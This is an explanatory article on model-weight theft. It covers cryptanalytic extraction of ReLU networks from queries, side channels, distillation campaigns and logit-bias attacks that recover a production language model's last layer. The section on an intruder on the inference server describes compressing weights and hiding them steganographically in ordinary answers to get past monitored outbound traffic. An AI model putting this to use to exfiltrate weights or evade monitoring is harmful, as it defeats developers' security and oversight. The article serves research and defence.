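# Stealing model weights through compression and side channels: attack methods and defences

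## What does it mean to steal a model's weights?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by training rather than by hand. Engineers choose the sequence of calculations, called the architecture, and training adjusts the weights until the calculations give useful answers. The trained weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has that file and knows the architecture can run the model on their own machines, retrain it or remove its restrictions, and the developer may never find out.

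Companies that sell access to a model tend to keep the file to themselves and let customers send inputs over the internet. A thief who copies the file avoids the expense of reproducing it honestly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) lists the costs as collecting training data, training many trial models to find good settings, and paying for the final run. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also describes attackers who want a copy for reconnaissance, so that they can study it in private and look for inputs that fool the original or for traces of its training data.

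Several kinds of partial access fall between that of a customer, who sees only the model's answers, and that of an administrator, who can copy the weight file. Researchers have found ways to obtain the weights using some of them.

### Weights, precision and file size

A network computes in layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and another learned number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

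Take a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2. For the inputs 4 and 1 the sum is 2 − 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and ReLU passes 1.2 on. For the inputs 1 and 4 the sum is −3.3, and ReLU returns zero. A whole layer does this for all its units at once:

output = ReLU(W·a + b)

Here *a* is the list of incoming numbers, *W* is the table (matrix) of weights and *b* is the list of biases. The output becomes the input of the next layer. Layers between the first input and the final answer are called "hidden" because a user never sees their values.

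One of the networks that Carlini and colleagues attacked has 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and one output, which makes 784 × 128 + 128 = 100,480 weights, excluding biases. They ran it in 64-bit arithmetic, so each weight takes 8 bytes and a file of the weights is about 0.8 megabytes.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that a large language model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each. That is 1.8 × 10¹² × 16 = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. Dividing by eight gives 3.6 × 10¹² bytes, or 3.6 terabytes.

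Precision, the number of bits per weight, is partly a matter of choice. Rounding each weight to fewer bits makes the file smaller and the model slightly worse. Brown and colleagues note that providers commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of the 16-bit size, so the file on a working server might be 1.8 or 0.9 terabytes instead of 3.6.

Some valuable sets of weights are tiny by comparison. A LoRA adapter (from "low-rank adaptation") is a small set of extra weights that adapts a base model to a task, such as drafting contracts in one firm's style. Training the adapter leaves a base matrix *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the adapted model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, one for every 256 in *W*. At 16 bits per weight,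 an adapter covering 200 such matrices takes up about 26 megabytes, which is all an attacker needs to steal if the base model is public.

### Exact, equivalent and approximate copies

A thief may obtain the exact weights, different weights that compute the same function, or a network that performs about as well as the original. Different weights can compute the same function because networks have symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave every output unchanged.

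Suppose a network has one hidden layer of *n* units and a single output:

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙ·ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c

Each term belongs to one hidden unit, where *w* holds the unit's incoming weights, *b* is its bias and *v* is its outgoing weight, and *c* is the output's bias. Swapping two units along with their weights and biases only swaps two terms of the sum, so the total stays the same. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same output.

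Rescaling also produces an equivalent network. For any positive number *s*, ReLU(*s*·z) equals *s*·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by *s* and dividing its outgoing weight by *s* leaves the unit's contribution unchanged. If the unit from the earlier example has an outgoing weight of 3, it contributes 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 on the inputs 4 and 1. Doubling its incoming weights and bias to 1, −2 and 0.4 raises the sum to 2.4, and halving its outgoing weight to 1.5 keeps the contribution at 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.6. Each unit can have its own *s*, so there are infinitely many equivalent networks.

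Jagielski and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can recover the exact weights of a ReLU network from its inputs and outputs alone. At best, an attacker can find one of the networks that behave identically to it, which they call functionally equivalent extraction. Such a copy is as good as the original for running the model or examining what its hidden units respond to. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that testing whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Carlini and colleagues use a looser definition, in which two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs.

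The size of the family depends partly on the activation function. Reordering works with any activation function, but rescaling in this form needs one that behaves like ReLU, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. ReLU networks may also have other symmetries. For example, a unit that stays at zero on every input can have almost any weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce extra symmetries, and proves that a sizeable part of the space of possible weights has none beyond reordering and rescaling.

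Most current language models do not use plain ReLU layers, but their weights are ambiguous in other ways. In the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind these models, the query and key matrices affect the calculation only through their product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix. The same holds for the *B* and *A* matrices of a LoRA adapter. Many models also use gated units, in which the output of one set of weights multiplies the output of a second set. Scaling a row of the second set and dividing the matching outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged.

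Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked such gated blocks and separately measured functional recovery, by comparing outputs, and storage recovery, by comparing each recovered number with the one in the file. In four experiments at the limited precision of ordinary hardware, the median output error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, yet no run reproduced every stored weight. "Recovered weights" in a paper does not always mean the exact numbers in the file, so it is worth checking which kind of recovery was measured.

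Jagielski and colleagues distinguish between the fidelity and the accuracy of an approximate copy. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. An accurate copy is right about as often as the original but may make different mistakes. For example, if the original misclassifies 10% of a set of pictures and the copy misclassifies a different 10%, with no overlap, they are equally accurate but agree on only 80% of the set. Accuracy may be enough for a thief who wants a working product, but one who plans to search the copy for inputs that fool the original needs fidelity.

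### Distillation copies behaviour, not weights

The usual way to make an approximate copy of a model is distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers. The new model can have a different architecture and size, and its weights need not be related to the original's. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

In September 2026 the FBI, the US National Security Agency and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint warning about distillation without permission, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have drawn billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from American models through millions of requests since at least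 late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They say the requests went through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from.

The dates in the agencies' account are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, well after R1 had come out. Perhaps the agencies mean later versions of the DeepSeek models. Other evidence supports the general pattern. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google had described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini.

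None of this activity requires obtaining any weights. The term "model extraction" can cause confusion because Lawfare and others use it as another name for distillation, while cryptographers use it for calculating the weights themselves. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) groups both under one heading but distinguishes copying a model's functions from recovering its parameters.

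A distilled model usually performs worse than its source, while a stolen copy performs just as well. Brown and colleagues report this shortfall in the published experiments on distillation, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the same point about foreign copies in an April 2026 memorandum, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation also calls for different defences. The agencies recommend watching for accounts that jump to maximum usage at once, sharing intelligence between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Providers can also limit the depth of reasoning in those answers or quietly route suspects to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These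 measures spoil a distiller's training data but do nothing against an intruder who can already read the weights file.

### Four positions of partial access

**A customer who sends queries** chooses inputs, sees outputs and tries to work backwards to the weights. Carlini and colleagues study an attacker who knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and receives the complete output in 64-bit precision. A customer of a commercial language model has much less access, since they can submit only text and receive only text or, at best, some probabilities. Shi and Fu's method also needs more access than such a customer has, because it queries one internal block directly. They say that deducing that block's responses from the model's final output is an unsolved problem.

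Some attackers can measure or touch the device that runs the model, since many models run on phones, cameras and small controllers that an attacker can buy. The chip's power draw and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. Engineers call such leaks side channels, meaning information that escapes through how a computation runs rather than through its result. Side channels change what is possible in principle, because the symmetry argument and other limits on query attacks assume that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered an equivalent network from power measurements of a microprocessor. An attacker with the device in hand can also disturb it during a calculation. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of such fault attacks, restates the impossibility of an exact copy with the condition that the answers are fault-free.

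Cloud providers often run several customers' programs on one machine. The programs cannot read each other's memory, but they may compete for the same cache, a small fast memory near the processor. By timing its own accesses, one program can infer which parts of the cache another has just used. These patterns reveal a network's architecture more readily than the values of its weights, and Carlini and colleagues cite cache attacks that recover such high-level details. Those attacks could give an attacker the knowledge of the architecture that Carlini and colleagues' own query attack assumes.

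**An intruder on the inference server.** Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and a server that does it must hold the weights in usable form. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who has broken into the server remotely and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot physically remove a drive. The attacker doesn't need to calculate the weights, so the difficulty is getting them out, which security researchers call exfiltration. Over an unmonitored connection of one gigabit per second, 3.6 terabytes would take eight hours to send. In their scenario, however, the defender limits outgoing traffic to what users need and inspects its format. The intruder therefore has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and send them to accounts the intruder controls.

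### Compression as a tool and as a leak

An intruder who can send out only a limited amount of data can compress the weights first. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed models must still answer quickly. A thief can accept a file that is unusable until it has been unpacked and retrained elsewhere. Brown and colleagues use this freedom to compress more heavily, and report ratios of 16x and above, which would reduce 3.6 terabytes to 225 gigabytes or less. The thief gets an approximate copy, but one made from the weights themselves rather than from the model's answers.

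Compression can also help an attacker who never sees the file. To save time and energy, some chips automatically compress data moving to and from memory, and the compressed size depends on the data. ReLU layers are a clear example because they output many zeros. Suppose a chip storing 1,000 unit outputs uses one bit per output to mark whether it is zero, plus 16 bits for each nonzero value. With 600 zeros, the result takes 1,000 + 400 × 16 = 7,400 bits. If one more output becomes zero, it takes 7,384 bits.

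Somebody who can observe only the amount of memory traffic can now tell how many units are active, and encrypting the traffic does not help if the amount is still visible. An attacker who also chooses the inputs can adjust them until the amount jumps, which happens when a unit switches between zero and active. Mathematicians call such an input a critical point, and Carlini and colleagues search for the same points using only a network's outputs.

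## Can weights be calculated from a network's answers?

For the simplest models, anyone who can send queries can find the weights with school algebra. A logistic classifier, of the kind that estimates the probability that an email is spam, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a bias and squashes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The squashing is reversible because the logarithm of p / (1 − p) equals w·x + b. Every answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. Suppose a classifier with two inputs returns 0.599 for the input (0, 0), 0.917 for (1, 0) and 0.354 for (0, 1). The logarithms are about 0.4, 2.4 and −0.6. The first is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1. A model with 784 inputs takes 785 queries, one for each weight and one for the bias. Carlini and colleagues credit Tramèr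 and colleagues (2016) with the first attack of this kind on linear models.

Hidden layers make the weights harder to calculate, because the unknown weights multiply one another and each ReLU discards negative values. An attacker who only collects other people's queries and answers faces a very hard problem. Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that even deciding whether some network of three units fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) that an attacker who chooses the inputs is unlikely to encounter this difficulty.

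### How a bend reveals a unit's weights

While no unit switches between active and inactive, the network is a chain of multiplications and additions, and its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. When a unit switches, this rate changes abruptly. The network's function is therefore piecewise linear, with flat pieces that meet at bends. Each bend is a critical point of some unit, where that unit switches.

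With an output bias of 1, the example unit from the previous section makes a complete network:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) + 1

An attacker who sees only f can hold x₂ at 1 and vary x₁. The output is 1 at both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1. It is 3.1 at x₁ = 3 and 4.6 at x₁ = 4, a slope of 1.5. The sloping line, extended back, meets the flat one at x₁ = 1.6, so (1.6, 1) is a critical point.

The attacker then compares the slopes on either side of that point. Along x₁, the slope is 0 on one side and 1.5 on the other. Along x₂, lowering the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while raising it changes nothing, so the slopes are −3 and 0. The differences, 1.5 and −3, are the unit's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. The attacker cannot separate the two factors but can take the ratio of the incoming weights, which is 1 to −2. The unit's sum is zero at the critical point, so with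 weights 1 and −2, 1.6 − 2 + b = 0 and the bias b is 0.4. With an outgoing weight of 1.5, the recovered unit is the doubled but equivalent unit described earlier.

In larger networks, other units add slopes of their own. None of them switches at this critical point, so they add the same amount on both sides and cancel out of the difference. But they make the unit's sign ambiguous. Write z for the recovered sum x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.4, and suppose that the slope along x₁ goes from 0.7 to 2.2. The term 1.5·ReLU(z) on top of a background slope of 0.7 would produce that change, but so would 1.5·ReLU(−z) on top of a background slope of 2.2. A wrong sign swaps the unit's active and inactive sides, and *Normal Alignment* (2026) explains that no rescaling can repair this. Cryptographers use "signature" for the unit's weights up to an unknown factor, and treat recovering the sign as a separate problem.

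### Recovering a network layer by layer

To find critical points in a network with many units, Carlini and colleagues pick a random line through the input space and compare the slopes of the output at two points on it. If the slopes differ, at least one unit has switched between those points. They extend the two straight pieces until they cross, as in the example, and query the network at the crossing. If the real output matches the predicted one, the crossing is a critical point. If not, the interval contains several bends, and they divide it further.

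A critical point doesn't directly show which unit caused it, or in which layer. The attacker therefore calculates a signature for every point as if it came from the first layer. Two critical points of the same first-layer unit give matching signatures. Points from deeper layers give vectors that match nothing else, and the attacker discards them. Once the attacker has recovered every first-layer unit and its sign, they can compute the values that enter the second layer for any input. They then repeat the attack as though the second layer were the first, which Carlini and colleagues describe as peeling off a layer.

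Deeper layers are harder to recover because an attacker can set each input freely but can only influence the hidden values indirectly. The attacker therefore nudges the input in many random directions and solves a system of equations. For any one input, about half of the units in the preceding layer are typically at zero, and the weights attached to them can't be recovered at that point. The attacker has to merge incomplete signatures from several critical points. If one point gives (2, 4, ?) and another gives (?, 6, 3), the shared middle entry shows that the second list needs multiplying by 2/3, and the merged signature is (2, 4, 2). The same comparison shows whether two points belong to the same unit, provided the lists share enough entries.

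Carlini and colleagues recovered complete networks with one, two and three hidden layers:

| Layer widths, from input to output | Weights | Queries | Largest error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | about 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | about 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Extracting the largest network took under an hour and about 30 queries per weight, but that network had only one hidden layer. The networks that could be extracted became much smaller as layers were added, mainly because of the difficulty of recovering the signs of the weights.

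### From exponential to polynomial sign recovery

When a layer is narrow enough compared with the layers before it, Carlini and colleagues can find the signs one at a time. They construct one input that raises a single unit's sum slightly above zero and another that lowers it slightly below, leaving the other units alone. The output stays the same on the inactive side, which settles the sign. But most networks of practical interest have a layer wider than the input, so the attacker can no longer change one unit without changing others. For these "expansive" networks, they try every combination of signs in a layer. There are about a million combinations for 20 units and about 10⁷⁷ for 256, so the running time grows exponentially with the layer's width, although the number of queries does not.

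Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exhaustive search. At a critical point of the target unit, their "neuron wiggle" moves the input in a direction that changes that unit's sum a lot and every other unit's only a little. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the expected change in each other unit's sum at about one sixteenth (1/√256) of the target's in a layer of 256 units. ReLU lets the large change through only on the target unit's active side, so the output tends to move more on that side. A single comparison of the two sides can mislead, so the attack repeats it at 200 critical points per unit and decides statistically which side is active.

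They tested this on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. Finding the sign for one unit took 234 seconds on average. The units in a layer can be processed in parallel, so they estimate that a 256-core computer would find all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes. A single core would need more than five days. In the last hidden layer, the wiggle got four of the 256 signs wrong. All its errors were among the decisions it had marked as uncertain, and a separate algebraic method recovered that layer without errors.

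Those 32 minutes cover only the signs. Recovering the signatures of such a deep network was a separate bottleneck. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that all earlier work had recovered signatures for at most three layers, and that one attempt ran for more than 36 hours without recovering a fourth. The paper traces the failures to systems of equations that contained too little information and to critical points from deeper layers that the attack wrongly assigned to the current layer. It corrects both problems and some of the numerical error.

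According to Chen and colleagues, later work by Foerster and colleagues found that the wiggle also commonly fails for some units, for instance when two units are very similar, and that extra critical points often don't help. Foerster and colleagues suggest trying every combination of signs for the doubtful units only. This is practical for four units, which have 16 combinations, but not for a hundred. It is fair to call the method "polynomial time" when its statistical assumptions hold, but one wrong sign left in a layer can ruin the recovery of every layer after it.

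### When the answer is only a label

The attacks so far use raw scores, known as logits, or probabilities calculated from them. Many services return only the highest-scoring category, such as "dog" or "cat". A label from ten categories carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and small changes to the input usually leave it the same, so the attacker has no slopes to measure.

The attacker can still map the border between two labels. They start with two inputs that receive different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them, which locates the border to within a billionth of the starting distance in about 30 queries. The border is also piecewise flat, and it can bend where a unit switches. In a network with three inputs, it is a surface of flat facets that meet in straight edges. The points where a given first-layer unit switches form a plane, which contains every edge that unit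 creates. One edge is not enough to identify the plane, since many planes contain the same line, but two non-parallel edges are. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives the unit's signature. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding statement for any network with at least three inputs.

*Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) recounts that the first such attack, published in 2024 by a team led by Chen, needed a polynomial number of queries but exponential time. At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and new co-authors presented a method that they said ran in polynomial time. To find a unit's sign, they move along the border in both directions from an edge and measure the distance before a unit in a later layer switches. This distance tends to be shorter on the active side.

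Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, challenged the claim. The claim assumes that the attacker can find enough bends for every unit, which is reasonable if each unit is on for a fair share of inputs and off for the rest. In trained networks, Ito and colleagues found units that are active on almost every input, which they call persistent. The number of queries needed to find an input that switches one off grows exponentially with depth, and a unit that never switches off has no bend to find. The attacker can ignore units that are always inactive, because they contribute nothing, but a persistent unit feeds into the next layer all the time, and leaving it out introduces errors large enough to stop the attack.

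Earlier researchers had noticed such units without treating them as a serious obstacle. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-active units in their trained networks and expected the next layer to absorb any that did occur. Ito and colleagues turn a similar idea into a method, which they call cross-layer extraction. For example, if a persistent unit always outputs 2a₁ + a₂ + 5, where a₁ and a₂ come from the previous layer, and a unit in the next layer multiplies that output by 3, the persistent unit contributes 6a₁ + 3a₂ + 15. The attacker cannot observe the persistent unit switching, but the next unit does switch, and its bends reveal the combined coefficients. The recovered weights differ from the originals but give the same answers as long as the persistent units stay on.

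How serious the objection is therefore depends partly on the attacker's goal. Recovering each unit's own weights may take exponentially many queries or be impossible, but an attacker who only wants a network that returns the same labels on almost all inputs can avoid this difficulty.

In the 2025 Eurocrypt paper, the sign experiments on trained models did not use labels alone, because they read the network's internal state to detect when units switched. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report what they believe is the first demonstration of the whole attack on a trained deep network using only labels. They replaced the walk along the border with a calculation on edges that the attacker has already collected, so it needs no extra queries. The calculation compares the angles between the unit's signature and the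 facets on either side, since these vary more on the active side. With 50 edges per unit, it found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units.

The networks that Ito and colleagues extracted in full were smaller, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and were trained on pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. At the full resolution of 784 pixels, such a six-layer network has about 14,000 weights. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, though these inputs were random noise rather than pictures. The result shows that a label-only attack on a trained network can succeed despite persistent units, because the method uses cross-layer extraction to fill gaps. Networks this small cannot show how the effort required grows with depth. Carlini and colleagues have since added a complete label-only demonstration to their own paper,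 but Ito and colleagues caution that its target network was constructed artificially rather than trained.

### Unknown architectures, convolutions and other activations

Almost all these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how wide each one is. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, show that the attack can reveal both when raw outputs are available. They guess that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and run part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is too high, the signatures in the next layer end in one zero for every surplus unit, so guessing 23 for a layer of 20 produces three zeros. They recovered both the architecture and the weights of a range of fully connected networks, including expansive ones. Hiding the architecture is therefore weak protection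 for networks that are otherwise open to extraction.

Convolutional networks, widely used for images, slide a small grid of weights across the picture and apply it at every position. Each position behaves like a unit whose weights are zero outside one patch. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on these networks without changes. The unchanged attack fails on networks that use max pooling, a common design that keeps only the largest value from each neighbourhood, because the output also bends wherever two values tie for largest. Later attacks use those ties as extra equations. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, also read the architecture from the pattern of zeros in the recovered vectors, which shows the size of the grid and how far it moves at each step. They report recovering the exact architecture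 of every model they tested, whether the attacker saw raw outputs or only labels, with few additional queries.

Other activation functions can disable parts of the attack. PReLU lets negative sums through at a reduced slope learned in training, so a unit affects the output on both sides of its critical point. Checking which side leaves the output unchanged therefore stops working, and the wiggle becomes unreliable. Chen and colleagues found new ways to recover each unit's sign and slope together, and used a single processor core to extract networks trained on handwritten digits. Their attack works with raw outputs, all the probabilities, or only the highest few probabilities. They also found that this family of attacks fails on highly expansive networks, a previously unreported limitation.

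Biswas and colleagues worked with Leaky ReLU, which is like PReLU but has a fixed slope. Their programs could read the target's gradients, hidden values and even its weights at some stages, yet their reconstructions of two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of pictures. On two very small networks, agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.9%. When they stopped the sign search from reading the target's weights, the signs became less accurate but agreement remained high, because final training on the target's labels made up for the mistakes. A high agreement score alone therefore does not show that an attacker has recovered the weights.

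This method does not work on networks with smooth activation functions, because those functions have no bends. Fefferman nonetheless proved in 1994 that exact knowledge of the outputs of a network with sigmoid units determines its weights, apart from trivial symmetries, though no finite set of rounded answers provides such knowledge.

### How far these attacks are from a deployed language model

Precision is the most fragile assumption. To measure a slope, the attacker compares outputs for two nearly identical inputs, and rounding errors can be larger than the difference between them. Carlini and colleagues found that even with 64-bit arithmetic, a simple version of their attack had errors of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer and 10⁻⁴ in the second, which made the third unrecoverable. They needed a refinement step that uses new critical points to correct each layer before starting the next. Canales-Martínez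 and colleagues found 64-bit arithmetic sufficient to recover the signs in eight layers, but expect considerably deeper networks to need more precision.

Language models commonly run at 16 bits or fewer. In 16-bit formats, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are at least 0.00098 apart. If the slope is 1.5, moving the input by 0.0001 changes the output by 0.00015, which rounding will usually erase. A larger step changes the output visibly but may cross the critical point of another unit. In deep networks with many units, the range of step sizes that avoids both problems is narrow.

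The number of queries would also be a problem. Extracting the 100,480-weight network took 30 queries per weight. At that rate, a model with 1.8 trillion weights would require 54 trillion queries. This is a crude extrapolation, but the total is more than three million times the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in the distillation campaigns against its Claude models. The experiments also assume that nobody notices or blocks an account that sends many almost identical, meaningless inputs in a row.

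A picture classifier accepts any numbers as pixel values, so an attacker can change one by a millionth. A language model accepts only tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker can't make such small changes to its input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed text inputs and transformers among the problems their method left open. A transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so the function also curves between its bends, and most current models use smooth or gated activations in their other layers.

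Better algorithms have steadily removed the assumptions about signs, labels and architecture, and the remaining ones may be removed too. But nobody has shown how to extend the method of finding bends in a small classifier to recover the full weights of a commercial language model. Researchers have calculated only the last layer of such models, which is easier to recover because there is no activation function between it and the next-token scores.

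## What does a language model's public interface reveal about its weights?

A language model scores the possible next tokens in two steps. Most of its layers turn the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, called the final hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector, *g*, by a matrix *W* that has one row of *h* weights for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W·g

The vocabulary is usually much larger than *h*, the model's width. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, 4,096 hidden numbers determine 32,000 logits. That model therefore cannot produce most lists of 32,000 logits, and *W* determines which ones are possible.

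### Why the outputs reveal the last layer

Take a toy model with five tokens and h = 2:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, g = (3, 1) | Prompt 2, g = (1, 2) | Prompt 3, g = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| blue | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| green | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| black | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| white | (−1, 3) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

An attacker sees only the three columns of logits. The third column is twice the first minus the second, and any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two. The outputs are therefore points in a five-dimensional space that all lie on one plane. The attacker can find *h* by collecting outputs until every new one is a combination of earlier ones.

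Real outputs contain rounding errors, so they are never exact combinations of one another. The attacker therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of outputs varies. Each direction has a singular value that measures how much the outputs vary along it. The three toy outputs have singular values of about 14.8, 6.8 and 0, so they vary in two directions. With rounding, the last value would be small instead of zero, and the attacker would look for the steepest drop between consecutive values.

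The outputs also reveal the last-layer matrix *W*, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*. Side by side, the first two columns of logits form a matrix with rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). A model with this matrix as its last layer, and with hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), would produce the same three outputs. The matrix equals *W*·*G*, where the columns of *G* are the real model's first two hidden vectors. The singular value decomposition gives a matrix of the same kind, but is more precise because it uses all the collected outputs.

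### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this algebra to recover weights from commercial language models. They first tested the method on six open models with up to 65 billion parameters, where they could check the answers. For five of the models, their estimate of the width was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions at its default precision.

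No commercial interface they knew of returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. A token's log-probability, the logarithm of its probability, equals its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the differences between logits are preserved. OpenAI and Google also offered logit bias, a setting that lets customers ban or encourage particular words by adding a chosen number to a token's logit before the probabilities are calculated.

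An attacker could use logit bias to lift any token into the visible list. If a token with a bias of 10 appeared 3 above the token that was normally most likely, its original logit was 7 below that token's. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gave the gap between each logit and the top one for a single prompt. These gaps are as useful as the logits themselves, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

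OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

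OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The width is cheaper to find than the whole layer because it takes the logits of only slightly more than *h* tokens for each prompt. One sentence in the paper says that the attack on the whole layer worked on all five models, but the results table marks three as not attempted, to protect the weights. For ada and babbage, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the tests on open models. To measure these errors, Carlini and colleagues first used the true weights to undo the unknown matrix *G*, which a real attacker could not do.

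Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Corrupted outputs can only make the width look larger, and developers tend to choose powers of two, so the team guessed that the true width was 4,096. Open models of that width typically have about 7 billion parameters, and the team suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo uses a similar number for each token. Both the width and the parameter count are inferred, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could be much larger in total.

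The two teams disagree about whether providers should close the leak. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a vulnerability and devote much of their paper to defences. Finlayson and colleagues would rather leave it open, because customers can use it to check which model they are getting. For example, if the outputs for a fixed prompt change but still lie in the same subspace, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. They also argue that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

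### The inner layers stayed out of reach

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 = 131 million weights, about 2% of the total, and in LLaMA 65B the share is 0.4%. The rest of the network lies behind nonlinear operations. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), even one of these stops the method from reaching a second layer, and the attack probably can't be extended to the whole model, at least not directly.

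An attacker can't recover even the last layer exactly as the developer stores it. At a width of 4,096, the unknown matrix *G* has 16.8 million entries. Carlini and colleagues prove that outputs alone can't determine *G* completely, because a transformer's inner layers can compensate for a rotation of the hidden vector. But the outputs can narrow it down. Most models normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* then stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who works out the ellipse's shape knows *G* up to a rotation, which removes about half of the unknowns.

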